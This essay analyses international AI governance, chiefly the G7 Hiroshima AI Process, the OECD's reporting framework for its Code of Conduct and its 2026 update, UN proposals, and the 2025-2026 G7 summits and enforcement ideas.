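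The internet is not wholly decentralised either. The authors write that it has no central governing body, but a single organisation, ICANN, coordinates its domain names. They acknowledge some limits of the comparison. AI raises far more public policy questions than the technical running of a network does, so it needs more government involvement. Networks have also spread harmful material. Engineers have had to add security and privacy to the internet after the fact, which makes it an awkward precedent because the authors want to manage AI's risks as they emerge.

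### Objections and replies

The UN's advisers object most strongly that many countries are left out. According to IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, only seven of the UN's 193 member states were party to all of seven prominent AI initiatives, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. The first figure means little, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 members could be party to all seven. The second seriously weakens the claim that the G7's work spreads widely. People in those 118 countries will also live with the effects of AI, but their governments had no say in these texts.

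Kerry and colleagues agree that membership must be wide enough for legitimacy, and they call for more outreach to governments, companies and civil society, especially in poorer countries. They would start with a small group and expand it. Later members could then adopt a text and perhaps influence how it works in practice, but they could not help write it. The Friends Group, for instance, began six months after the G7 had finished the Code.

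The two sides are closer than the argument suggests, because the advisers also expected many institutions to take part. In their final report of September 2024, they urged the UN to lay the foundations of a "globally inclusive and distributed architecture", according to the United Nations. They wanted the UN to be the base of the system, whereas Meltzer and his co-authors treat it as one important part. In the 2025 paper, Meltzer and his co-authors see the UN's role as mainly to draw attention to AI for development and bring together the countries, companies and funders that can expand access.

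There is a good case for giving the UN more than that. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone’s Future. Its Governance Can’t Belong to a Few* points to the International Civil Aviation Organization. From 1944, governments used it to replace differing national rules with one global framework, which helped make flying very safe. Aircraft are easier to define and inspect than AI models, but the example shows that a global body can handle a complicated technology. The UN can also agree on general texts quite quickly. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted one resolution on AI from the US and another from China, and each country supported the other's.

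UN members found it harder to agree when money and authority were involved. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they approved a scientific panel and regular dialogues on AI governance but did not support an AI fund run by the UN Secretariat. China wanted the UN to play a central role in building poorer countries' AI capacity, while the US preferred to work with companies and other outside groups. Kerry and colleagues take this as evidence that the UN can settle little while the two countries are rivals. The same rivalry would limit any forum that included both, and a forum without China cannot make rules for Chinese developers.

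Having so many bodies leads to duplication. The authors answer that overlapping efforts are "natural experiments", some of which will succeed and some fail. But experiments are useful only if someone compares the results and ends the efforts that fail, and the authors do not say who would. GPAI is the best example both for and against having many bodies. When it ran into trouble, the OECD was there to take over, as the theory predicts, but the governments' remedy was to reduce the number of bodies by one. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) take a position in between: they would also build on the existing institutions, but they consider them weak and put more emphasis on coordinating them and increasing their capacities.

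A system with no centre also leaves room for rivals. In July 2026, 29 countries signed up to a new AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). They included Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia, which also belong to the Friends Group. These four countries may become a useful link between the two camps, but their support for the Hiroshima process does not commit them to the G7's side.

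Kerry and colleagues say least about enforcement. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group that supports the Hiroshima process, told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It asked for enforceable laws based on the Hiroshima principles, according to the group's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Kerry and colleagues expect national governments to provide much of the response to known risks, and they include the Council of Europe's binding AI treaty in their network. They greatly overstate the treaty's support, writing that 46 member states and 36 others had signed it. Ten parties, including the EU, signed when it opened in September 2024.

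In 2023, Meltzer proposed making parts of the Code binding through trade agreements. The 2025 paper notes that such agreements have done little on AI so far and recommends including AI in all digital trade talks, but it does not take up his proposal for the Code.

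## What became of the Hiroshima process, 2025 and 2026

The OECD opened the reporting framework for the Code of Conduct on 7 February 2025, three days before Meltzer and his co-authors published their case for linked forums. They used the framework as an example of how one body can build on another's work. The framework has since become the busiest part of the Hiroshima process, although the G7's leaders have turned to other questions about AI.

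Meltzer was one of ten people who wrote the most detailed study of the framework, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which assessed the first round of reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). He did the work at Brookings, but by the time the study came out on 21 January 2026 he had joined Amazon Web Services to work on global AI policy. Amazon donates to Brookings and had filed one of the reports in the study. Meltzer does not seem to have commented publicly on later events. Kerry, Renda and Wyckoff, his co-authors in 2025, have continued to write about the summits without him.

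### How the framework works

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered how an organisation finds and measures risks, how it manages them and protects its systems, what it publishes about its models, who inside it is responsible, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and how it tries to spread the benefits of AI. Organisations answered in their own words, at any length. They could write about a single model, the whole company or a mixture.

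Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI may take part if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or another country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. This excludes Chinese developers. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 members of the Friends Group whose organisations also could not report, even though their governments had endorsed the process. The 13 include Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, as well as three EU countries whose position is unclear.

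Nobody checks whether the answers are true. In the first round, the OECD secretariat confirmed only that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links. Each report appears in full under the organisation's name, and organisations that file may be listed under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code. A company that lied might still get into trouble with its customers or a consumer protection agency.

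### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026, the OECD list had 60 reports, 25 filed in 2025 and 35 in 2026, from 44 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years, and Google apparently did too. Amazon filed only in 2025. Cohere, the leading Canadian developer, joined in 2026. Most of Japan's large technology and telecoms companies are also on the list.

Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have not filed reports on how they apply the Code. Neither has Inflection, which, like Meta, was one of the seven companies whose 2023 promises to the White House supplied much of the Code's content. Many of the organizations that did file, such as a Korean preparatory school and the operator of the Paris metro, do not develop the most advanced AI.

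Participation is also uneven across countries. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the first 24 reports. France supplied none in 2025, but in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency, ten of the 19 organisations reporting for the first time were French. No organisation listed under the UK or Italy has ever filed, although the framework took shape under Italy's presidency. The most likely explanation is that companies report when their own government encourages them to, and that the OECD has limited power to recruit them by itself.

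### What the reports contain

The OECD analysed the first 20 reports in September 2025. Its upbeat press release, which appears in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing. These organisations chose to report and described their own practices, so the analysis cannot show how well developers in general manage risk.

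Bogen and colleagues tried to get around this by looking beyond the companies that had reported. They read 24 submissions, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of the framework's designers and potential users. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey's percentages are weak evidence about the wider AI community. Even in this interested group, about half knew of the framework but not in detail.

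The reports were hard to compare. According to the appendix in Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's report is 10 pages long and Microsoft's is 60. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some wrote as developers and others as deployers, because the instructions left them unsure which role to report on.

Much of the content was also vague. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would let a reader judge whether the programmes worked. Most did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. This was partly because many questions had the form "does your organisation do this?" A company asked about privacy could answer that it had a privacy policy without explaining, say, how it removed personal details from training data.

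A third of the submissions relied heavily on links to other pages. Bogen and colleagues suspect that the companies under the closest scrutiny, which were best able to give detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail and pointed to their own published documents instead. Linking is not always evasion, since a model's safety report may contain far more than a questionnaire could. But the linked pages can change or vanish, and readers who want to compare two companies have to find most of the information themselves.

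All this supports what Meltzer wrote in 2023, that governments would need to agree on what companies should report and in what format. The G7 and the OECD had agreed on the questions but had not set a format for the answers. Their choice had some merit, because a format detailed enough to compare OpenAI with Google would have confused the preparatory school. Participants also found the exercise useful internally, for example in working out who was responsible for what, and a stricter format might have drawn fewer of them.

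Bogen and colleagues recommend keeping the open questions but adding some structured ones, along with more numbers, examples of good answers, and a statement of which parts an outsider has audited. They also suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI, which is close to Meltzer's 2023 procurement idea. They concede that companies may resist comparisons that expose their weaknesses. University of Tokyo researchers who interviewed 11 of the participants met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring reports. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework, fewer than half had filed a report.

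### The May 2026 update

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The format is simpler and more structured, mainly to attract small firms. It also covers AI agents and links to an OECD catalogue of tools, so an organisation can name the ones it uses.

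These changes deal with several complaints about the first round. Model developers should now be easier to compare, though that depends on how much detail they choose to give. The update does not address verification.

More than 50 organisations, including Mistral and Amazon, pledged to report under the new version. Of the 55 named in the OECD announcement, only about 20 had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. The OECD takes reports at any time, so the others can still submit theirs, but they have missed the 1 September cut-off for its next analysis.

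Meltzer's claim that the OECD carries the G7's work forward has held up best of those he made about the process. In December 2025 the G7's digital ministers met in Montréal and asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand, according to CAIDP, an advocacy group that wants the Hiroshima principles turned into law. Version 2.0 followed within six months. Ministers at a GPAI meeting also named wider participation in the framework among their priorities, according to the OECD, so GPAI has been of some use to the process since the merger. The OECD cannot oblige a company to report, or to report truthfully, and no G7 government has given it the means to do so.

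### From Kananaskis to Évian

The G7's leaders were meanwhile losing interest in the Code. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, they issued a statement on AI for prosperity that does not contain the word "safety", as Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. Its main initiatives were a competition to speed up the use of AI in government and a roadmap to help smaller businesses adopt it. The Hiroshima process still appeared in an annex to the roadmap, as a way to "foster trust".

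AI remained on the G7's agenda. Digital matters made up 47 percent of the commitments in the Kananaskis declarations, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). But the leaders now treated AI chiefly as a source of growth, and each government was competing for a share of it. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (2025), Shamir and Khullar argue that the G7 could have done more without anyone giving up a competitive advantage. They propose joint research on dangerous capabilities, shared intelligence about AI-enabled attacks, collaboration on export controls, and coordinated company disclosure that builds on the Code.

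Japan kept the process going through the Friends Group, which met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026 and announced an Action Plan for the year. Japan had also gathered a Partners' Community of 38 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, to help member governments and encourage developers to report. In May the G7's digital ministers welcomed the revised framework, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. They also reaffirmed their support for the process as a way to coordinate how countries assess and reduce AI risks, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*.

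Less than three weeks later the leaders met at Évian, France, and adopted nine declarations. None of the declarations mentioned the Hiroshima process, according to an FCAI briefing that Meltzer did not sign, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

The other G7 leaders had a more urgent worry, because they had learned that Washington could cut off their access to American AI models overnight. On 12 June the US government had barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on unspecified national security grounds. To comply, Anthropic had to suspend the models for every customer (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI".

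On the last day the leaders had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller developers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the countries to cooperate on access to frontier models, trade in chips, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and to leave China out. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum for testing. Constantin reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

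Bitter credits the leaders with agreeing on common standards for assessing AI models, but the passage he quotes is narrower. It comes from their declaration on children's safety online, and in the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the assessments are meant to judge the impact on minors. The leaders also asked a G7 group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models.

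In 2023, Meltzer thought the G7 was the most likely place for effective discussions on AI. The lunch is good evidence that it still is, because few other meetings could bring together those heads of government and those executives. But the result was mostly discussion. The executives brought the proposals, and they wanted a new body under American leadership. Meltzer and his co-authors had argued in 2025 that G7 countries have jurisdiction over the main developers. After 12 June, it was hard to describe the seven countries as sharing that power.

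Kerry and colleagues had also claimed that a network of forums copes with "setbacks or failures at any single point". The network did cope with the leaders' silence at Évian, a small setback of this kind. Nineteen of the 35 reports from 2026 have a reporting period after June, and the OECD published 31 reports on a single day in October. The suspension of Anthropic's models was a much harder test. The other governments could not get access restored through the OECD, the Friends Group or any other forum in the network, and had to take the matter up with Washington. The network can keep a procedure running when leaders ignore it, but it cannot replace the cooperation of the United States, where most of the leading models are built.

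### Proposals for enforcement and confidential disclosure

Two weeks after the summit Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, replied to the executives in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He would accept common standards if governments and civil society helped to write them and if companies had to comply. His main precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards are nominally voluntary, but a country that ignores them risks a place on a blacklist and trouble in financial markets. He also cites the Basel rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce. (He dates the Basel Committee to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis. Central banks had founded it in 1974.)

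Like Meltzer's 2023 plan, Wheeler's has governments agree on a text together and then enforce it at home. Wheeler is more concerned with competition and wants standards on matters such as smaller developers' access to computing power. Both plans need American support. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government access to new models before release and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, so enforceable standards would have required a change in American policy.

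Participants in the FCAI's July 2026 dialogue raised a less ambitious idea. They complained that they could still see little of how frontier developers manage risk internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish. According to Tanner and colleagues, they suggested deciding which information should be public and which should go only to official institutions and evaluators. This would suit findings about dangerous capabilities that companies have good reason to withhold. The first-round rules already let the OECD request supporting information that it would not publish, but someone qualified to judge that information would also have to read it.
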